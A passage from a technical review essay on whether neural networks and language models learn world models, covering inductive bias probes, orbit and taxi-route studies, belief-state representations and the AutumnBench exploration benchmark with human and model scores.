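3. Record the labels that the copy gives to other sequences.
4. Repeat this with 100 different random labellings, starting from a fresh copy each time.

The labels are arbitrary, so the only sensible way to extend them to other sequences is by state. A network that has learned the three-state box and is given the label 1 after AA should also output 1 after B. One score measures how often sequences that lead to the same state get the same label, and the other measures how well the network separates sequences that lead to different states. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 means the labels carry no information about the states.

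The researchers trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. The state in Newton's mechanics consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, so the researchers replaced the random labels with random linear functions of these quantities. They compared the transformer with an "oracle", a simple model that received the true state. The transformer often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

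They also fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet. A program that searches for formulas then looked for the law that best fitted the network's predictions. Newton's law says that force is proportional to m₁m₂/r². On five samples of solar systems, the program found five different laws, including

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

in which distance plays no part. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from the oracle every time. This shows that the network's predictions did not follow Newton's law, but not that the network contained five laws of its own, because the program will return some formula for almost any set of numbers.

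The comparison with the oracle is also uneven. The simulated planets are so light that their masses barely affect their orbits, so the network couldn't work out the strength of the force from an orbit alone. The training data partly made up for this by including two force values from each test orbit. But the network also failed in a version with two bodies of similar mass, where the masses can be worked out from the orbits. Three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, mostly did poorly when given ten force values from an orbit and asked for the other 440, though they weren't told that the values were forces.

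The researchers compared different kinds of network on a simpler problem, a walk along a line of five positions. Every network always predicted a legal move. An LSTM, an older design that compresses the whole history into a fixed-size memory, scored 0.78 for treating the same state alike and 0.92 for telling different states apart. The transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68. All the networks were more likely to confuse two states if the same moves were legal in both. For example, a network fine-tuned to draw the Othello board often drew a wrong board that had exactly the right legal moves.

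*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the failure with orbits to how the original study encoded positions. That study divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own random starting code, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues instead gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers, with some noise to make the model more robust.

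What the new network learned depended on how many past positions it was given. With the last 100, a linear probe could recover the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² = 0.998, where 1 is a perfect fit), but the force less well (about 0.9). With only the last two, the probe could recover the force almost perfectly (0.999), but the ellipse less well (about 0.9). The researchers call the first model Keplerian and the second Newtonian.

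Both models fit every orbit in the data, and the Keplerian one predicts them more accurately because it is less sensitive to noise. The Newtonian model should adapt faster if something knocks the planet off course. It uses only the last two positions, so it would soon follow the new orbit, while a Keplerian network that fits one ellipse to the last 100 positions would still be including points from the old one. Liu and colleagues expect the Newtonian model to generalise better to unfamiliar cases, but they didn't test this. They also kept the sun's mass fixed, so their network never had to learn how mass affects force.

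### Beliefs about hidden states

A taxi's moves determine its position exactly, but when a process is random and its state is hidden, the best a predictor can do is keep a probability for each state. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether transformers do this. Its first process had three hidden states and produced a stream of three symbols. Each belief is a set of three probabilities, one for each hidden state, and the paper plots it as a point in a triangle. For this process, the points form a fractal.

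They trained a small transformer on the symbols alone, then fitted a linear map from the 64 activations in its last layer to the three probabilities. The fractal appeared, even for histories they hadn't used to fit the map. It disappeared when they shuffled which beliefs went with which histories.

A second process shows that such beliefs can cover more than the next symbol. It produces two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. After the first bit, the second is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the first bit still helps predict the third, because if the second is 1, the third will be the opposite of the first. The transformer's activations distinguished histories like these, which give the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for later ones. Distances between activations matched distances between ideal beliefs (R² = 0.95)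 much better than they matched distances between next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31). This structure was split across several layers.

These processes had at most five hidden states, and Shai and colleagues didn't test whether the network uses the beliefs. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) extends the work to several hidden processes at once. The network keeps nearly separate beliefs for each process.

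*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used text closer to ordinary language. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while a hidden variable with eight values influenced its choice of words. The variable moved round a ring, staying at each value for about 20 tokens (words or parts of words). A new transformer trained on the text tracked the ideal beliefs about this variable with an R² of 0.49. A control network, trained on text where the variable jumped to any value at random, reached 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the score therefore came from recognising the current value in the text, and only about 0.08 from having learned how the variable moves.

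Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, explain why training on the next symbol doesn't guarantee such beliefs. A transformer can look back over the whole record at every step, so it doesn't need to keep a complete summary. They also trained the network to predict its own next internal state from its current one and the next symbol. They prove that if both predictions are perfect, the internal state contains everything in the history that matters for the future.

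On the random taxi walks, Teoh and colleagues' method raised compression from 0.65 with ordinary training to 0.71, and the share of valid routes under 75% random detours from 85% to 95%. Their results with ordinary training were already better than the original study's (0.50 and 74%), perhaps because they trained for six passes through the data instead of one. A rival method that predicts several turns ahead also reached 95% on detours.

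### Different data or different tests?

Some of the disagreements come from the training data. In the taxi study, Vafa and colleagues applied the same measures to two versions of Othello-GPT. The version trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression, and at least 96% of its games stayed legal however often the researchers forced a different move. The version trained on tournament games scored 0.00, and only 5% of its games stayed legal when they replaced one move in ten at random.

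The tournament version had far fewer games to learn from, so quantity may matter as well as variety, but quantity is unlikely to explain the taxi results. The varying-traffic model was the same size as the random-walk model and had more than a third as much data, yet its compression score was a tenth as high. Beckmann and colleagues found the same difference in the models' activations. Their codes reliably identified 99.6% of intersections in the random-walk model, but only 17.1% in the varying-traffic model and 12.7% in the shortest-route model.

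The two sides disagree about the random-walk model because they tested the same network differently. Beckmann and colleagues looked for a map in its activations, while Vafa and colleagues judged the routes it produced. Whether the model "has" the map depends on which test defines having one. The routes should matter more to someone who wants to use the model for directions.

The Othello results also depend on the test. A transformer trained on 20 million games scored 0.70 and 0.62 on the inductive bias probe, while an untrained one scored 0.71 and 0.84. But after fine-tuning to predict which colour had more discs, the trained network was right 95.6% of the time and the untrained one 75.4%. Training had given the network useful information about the board, but the network didn't use the board to generalise arbitrary labels from 100 examples.

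Liu and colleagues used a different encoding and simpler solar systems than the first orbit study, and they probed the network's activations instead of fine-tuning it on new tasks. They can easily read the force from the activations, but they haven't shown that their network would pass the fine-tuning test that the first one failed.

### What accuracy shows about untried actions

Vafa and colleagues prove that a model has recovered the whole state machine if it allows exactly the legal next moves after every possible history. But accuracy on a record is an average over only the histories that the recorded behaviour produced, so even a perfect score doesn't show that the model is right about other histories.

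In the random taxi walks, only 0.1% of positions come at least 60 moves into a ride and at least 20 moves from the destination. A model that got all of these wrong could still be 99.9% accurate on those walks. On the longer trips that Beckmann and colleagues tested, such positions make up 5.4% of the total, so the same model would get about one turn in 19 wrong.

As in Suwandi's examples, the strength of accuracy as evidence depends on how often the record includes the situations and actions in question. Random walks include every legal turn, so high accuracy on them is some evidence of how well a model will handle detours. Accuracy on shortest routes is almost no evidence, because they leave out most turns.

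## Questions put to agents after free exploration

Researchers can test what an agent knows about actions that a record leaves out by letting it explore and then questioning it. In WorldTest, a procedure from Warrier and colleagues, the agent first explores an environment without any reward. It then has to act in an altered version of that environment, which the researchers build so that succeeding there amounts to answering a question about the original. The score depends only on what the agent does, so the same test works for a person, a neural network or a program.

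### The six steps of WorldTest

A function τ turns the original environment M into a test:

τ(M, ξ) = (M′, R, H)

Here M′ is the altered environment, R is the scoring rule and H is the number of steps. The details that vary from one test to the next, such as which cells to hide, make up ξ. A test runs like this:

1. The researchers tell the agent what type of question to expect, what actions it will have and how they will score it, but not ξ.
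2. The agent explores M for as long as it likes. It can reset M to its starting state at any time.
3. When the agent decides to stop, the researchers draw ξ at random and build the test.
4. The agent uses its internal model to choose a policy for M′.
5. It follows that policy for H steps.
6. The researchers compute the score from the resulting history.

Because ξ comes after the exploration, the agent can't practise the particular question, but it can prepare for that type of question. For example, an agent that expects to be asked to spot a changed rule should check every rule it can find. The resets also make its task easier, as they do for L*.

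### One treasure hunt, three questions

AutumnBench applies WorldTest to 43 grid worlds, with three questions about each, for a total of 129. Most of the grids are 16 × 16. Some are board games such as Nim, and others imitate sandcastles or growing plants. The agent can press any of four arrow keys, click on any cell, or wait for one step. It sees only the colours of the cells, and the rest of the program's state is hidden. In 17 of the worlds, the same action in the same state can have different results.

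The paper illustrates its programming language, Autumn, with a treasure hunt on a 5 × 5 grid. Consider a version with one visible treasure and one hidden one. The arrow keys move a grey probe, and a click on the hidden treasure turns its cell gold. A blue bar along the top row gives a rough distance from the probe to the nearest treasure, whether or not that treasure is visible. The program takes the squared distance, adds −1, 0 or 1 at random, and turns that many cells plus one blue, up to five. If the visible treasure is at column 2, row 2 and the hidden one at column 1, row 4 (counting from 0), the bar behaves like this as the probe moves down the left edge:

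| Position of the probe | Squared distance to nearest treasure | Blue cells |
|---|---|---|
| column 0, row 2 | 4 | 4 or 5 |
| column 0, row 3 | 2 | 2, 3 or 4 |
| column 0, row 4 | 1 | 1, 2 or 3 |

A single reading is unreliable, but the program draws a new random number at every step, so an agent that waits in one cell will see all the lengths and can work out the distance. In the bottom row, it learns that a treasure is one cell away, either directly above the probe or to its right. The probe just came from the cell above, where the distance was not zero, so the treasure must be to the right.

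In a masked-frame question, the agent steps through a record of play in which part of the grid becomes hidden, then picks that part's final contents from six options. Suppose the record includes all the readings in the table, followed by a click on column 1, row 4, with the bottom row hidden. An agent that understands the bar will pick the option with a gold cell there, while one that takes the bar for decoration can't tell whether the click found anything.

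In a change-detection question, one rule changes partway through play, and the agent has to name the step when it changed. For example, the left key might start to move the probe right once the probe has reached the bottom row. Naming the correct step, or the one before it, scores 1, and later answers score less. If the change came at step 20, naming step 40 scores 0.71 and step 60 scores 0.44. Even a very late answer scores about 0.2, but a false alarm scores zero. An agent that never waited while exploring might make this mistake by reporting the first time the bar flickers by itself.

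In a planning question, the agent has to make part of the grid match a target, and it can no longer reset. The target might be a completely black top row, which appears only when the probe is on a treasure and the random number is −1. The agent should therefore move to the gold cell and wait, with a one in three chance of success at each step. If it has never seen a black top row, it has to work this out from the rule.

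### Scores of people and models

Warrier and colleagues recruited 517 people online. Each person solved five problems of one type, and 20 people tried each problem. The researchers gave the same problems to five models of 2025 as text, with each grid written out as lists of colour names. They later added Claude Opus 4.6, a model of 2026:

| Model | Masked frames | Changed rule | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
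| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.2% | 19.8% | 55.8% |
| o3 | 27.9% | 22.2% | 32.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30.2% | 9.5% | 34.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.6% | 11.6% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.6% | 20.3% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 19.5% | 7.7% | 20.9% |

Overall, the five older models scored between 15.7% and 27.5%, Opus 4.6 scored 39.9%, and people scored 90.2%. On 12 of the 43 worlds, every model scored zero on every question.

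Opus 4.6's result is the newest published for AutumnBench, and it probably understates what the best models can do now. ARC Prize's *Results* page now lists models from three companies at nearly 100% on ARC-AGI-3, up from almost 0% in March 2026.

An agent could match or beat some of the scores in the table without learning anything. Guessing gives 16.7% on masked frames. An agent that pressed keys and clicked at random reached 39.9% of the planning goals, more than any of the five 2025 models, but it had up to 1,000 steps, far more than some of them used. For example, Claude 4 Sonnet's whole record of a problem, including exploration, averaged about 13,000 tokens, enough for at most about 50 grids of 16 × 16 cells. Random play also triggered the rule change within 1,000 steps 80% of the time, so an agent that played at random and then named the last step would score at least 16% on change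 detection.

Across the six models, AutumnBench scores ranked much like scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software (a rank correlation of 0.89), but change-detection scores alone did not (0.26). Warrier and colleagues suggest that change detection needs a skill that other benchmarks don't test directly. The change-detection scores may also be mostly noise, since they are so close to those of uninformed play.

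People did equally well in random and deterministic worlds, while the models did better in the random ones. Two requirements may make the right answers stand out more in random worlds, so this result doesn't show that randomness helps a model learn. A masked-frame question in a random world must have one right answer however the random events turn out, and a changed rule counts only after it produces something that was impossible before.

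The researchers also ranked the five models by cost per problem. Average scores rose with cost in 25 worlds but not in the other 18, which tended to be either very easy or very hard. The researchers take this as a sign of limits that more computing can't remove. But they compared five different models, each with one attempt per problem, so the results don't show what any one model would gain from more computing. Within individual models, longer histories made no difference to o3's scores and raised Qwen's only slightly.

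### How the scoring favours people

For the human figure of 90.2%, Warrier and colleagues took the 80th percentile of the 20 people's scores on each problem, rather than the average. They did this because some recruits make little effort and they wanted the figure to represent an engaged person. On a yes-or-no problem, the human score is full marks if about five of the 20 people succeed. Each model had only one attempt, to limit cost.

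The difference could be large. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving any given problem. With one attempt per problem, it will score about 30%. With 20 attempts per problem and the human scoring rule, it would succeed five or more times on 76% of the problems and score at least 76%. But if the model always solves the same 30% of problems and fails the rest, it will score 30% under either rule. Single attempts can't show which case is closer to the truth. Running each model 20 times would settle it, and so would comparing the models with the average person.

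Unlike the models, people also saw a coloured picture, had an interactive tutorial, and could improve with practice over their five problems. But they had to keep up with a grid that advanced three to eight times a second, while the models had no time limit between steps.

### Poor experiments or stubborn beliefs?

Warrier and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap. One is that the models choose poor experiments, and in particular don't treat resetting and waiting as ways to learn. Resets and waits each made up about 12.5% of people's distinct actions. For every model, the two together made up less than 7%. People reset at least once in every world, while Claude 4 Sonnet never reset in 31 of the 43 worlds.

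People also used resets more systematically than the models did. A good way to isolate a rule is to repeat an earlier sequence with one change. On the three-state box, an agent might press A, A, B, then reset and press A, A, A. The researchers measured how much of the sequence before each reset reappeared, in order, after it. The average was 0.64 for people and between 0.19 and 0.36 for the models.

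These habits don't explain the differences among the models, though. Of the five models from 2025, o3 had the least systematic resets and the highest score, and Claude 4 Sonnet reset in the fewest worlds and came second. The figures for waiting are also hard to compare, because the human version of the game recorded a wait several times a second whenever a person did nothing, even if they were pausing to think.

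The models also had enough to learn from. They saw 69% to 83% of the rules in each world's program take effect at least once, compared with 92.5% for people. A model tended to score higher when it saw more of the rules, but the correlations were between 0.29 and 0.40, so the share of rules it saw accounts for at most about 16% of the variation in its scores.

The other explanation is that models don't revise their beliefs when the evidence contradicts them. The paper's example comes from Claude 4 Sonnet's notes on a world with a single blue cell. Claude pressed each arrow key, watched the cell move, and concluded that the left key moved it right and the other three moved it left. In the test record, the cell moved in several directions while nobody pressed anything. Claude noted the contradiction and tried a series of new patterns, but it still chose the option whose blue cells best matched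 where clicks had landed several steps earlier.

This example also supports the first explanation, since waiting for a few steps during exploration would have shown that the cell moved by itself. Claude had thought of checking for "automatic progression", but it used the command "step", which was listed in its instructions but worked only in the test. When nothing happened, it concluded that nothing in the world moved on its own. So a confusing list of commands contributed to what looks like a failure of reasoning.

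Other parts of the setup may have held the models back. Their private reasoning did not carry over from one turn to the next, and the same condition sharply lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3. The models were prompted to explore "efficiently", which could have discouraged resets. They were also told that they could see only the most recent states, although each call contained the full history.

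Warrier and colleagues tried three other prompts on 24 of the problems. Claude 4 Sonnet's score ranged from 6% to 26% depending on the prompt, while o3's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's varied by less than seven percentage points. No prompt brought a model close to the human score, but these trials did not change what the models could remember.

A more direct test would be to exchange exploration records, giving the model the record of a person who answered correctly and giving people the model's record. If the model then did well and the people did badly, the model's choice of experiments would explain the gap. To test for stubborn beliefs, researchers could show the contradictory evidence both to the model that explored and to a fresh copy without its notes. If the fresh copy did better, the first model's earlier beliefs were keeping it from using the evidence. Repeating both tests with the model's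 private reasoning preserved would show how much of the gap the harness causes.

In *MapShift*, a newer benchmark, agents also explore without a reward. The researchers then make one controlled change to the world's distances, its connections, its dynamics or the meaning of things in it. The agents face separate tasks of inference, planning and adaptation, in matched versions with and without the change. The researchers chose this design because earlier tests could fail to distinguish between remembering the world, updating beliefs about it, and planning with the updated beliefs.

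### What other kinds of evaluation miss

Learned simulators are usually evaluated by their error in predicting the next frame. In the world with the blue cell, a predictor that always repeats the last frame gets 254 of the 256 cells right whenever the cell moves, even though it has learned nothing. Counting only the cells that change would reveal this failure, but it wouldn't reveal errors in situations missing from the test record. Such gaps are how the models trained on shortest taxi routes could look almost perfect.

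Task reward measures something people want, but an agent can earn it with a poor model. Random play reached the planning goal every time in nine of AutumnBench's worlds. An agent can also fail with a perfect model. Warrier and colleagues built an agent that had the true program of every world, and it did worse than people on all three types of question. It only searched for plans of up to ten steps, and it looked for rule changes by trying random actions.

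An agent that knows its goal before it explores freely may still learn only what helps it reach that goal. In Epoch AI's benchmark based on the game Earthborne Rangers, an agent normally plays ten times and only the last two count, so it can use the first eight to experiment. However, it will be scored on the same game with the same aim, so it has no reason to learn about anything that doesn't affect its score.

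*Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability* (2026) measures success and knowledge of untried actions separately. One of its comparison models was a recurrent network of the kind Dreamer uses, trained to predict rewards and values as well as observations. This model succeeded in 52% to 58% of episodes, depending on the set of tasks. It scored only 0.63 to 0.66 on a measure of how well it distinguished the results of different actions, where 0.5 is chance. About a quarter of its planning failures came from plans it had wrongly predicted would go well.

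Unlike a score, inspecting the agent's model can show where a fault lies. In Schema, for example, a failed replay shows the exact step that a rule got wrong. But inspection requires access to the model and some idea of its format, so it can't be used to compare a program with a person. It can also find knowledge that the agent fails to use. One network, for example, contains a street map but still gives impossible directions.

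Questions after exploration avoid most of these problems, but three questions about a world can't cover all its rules. In the treasure hunt, an agent that understands only the blue bar could answer the masked-frame question correctly, and one that understands nothing has a one in six chance of guessing the answer. If researchers asked more questions about each world, guessing would matter less, and the wrong answers would show which rules the agent had missed.
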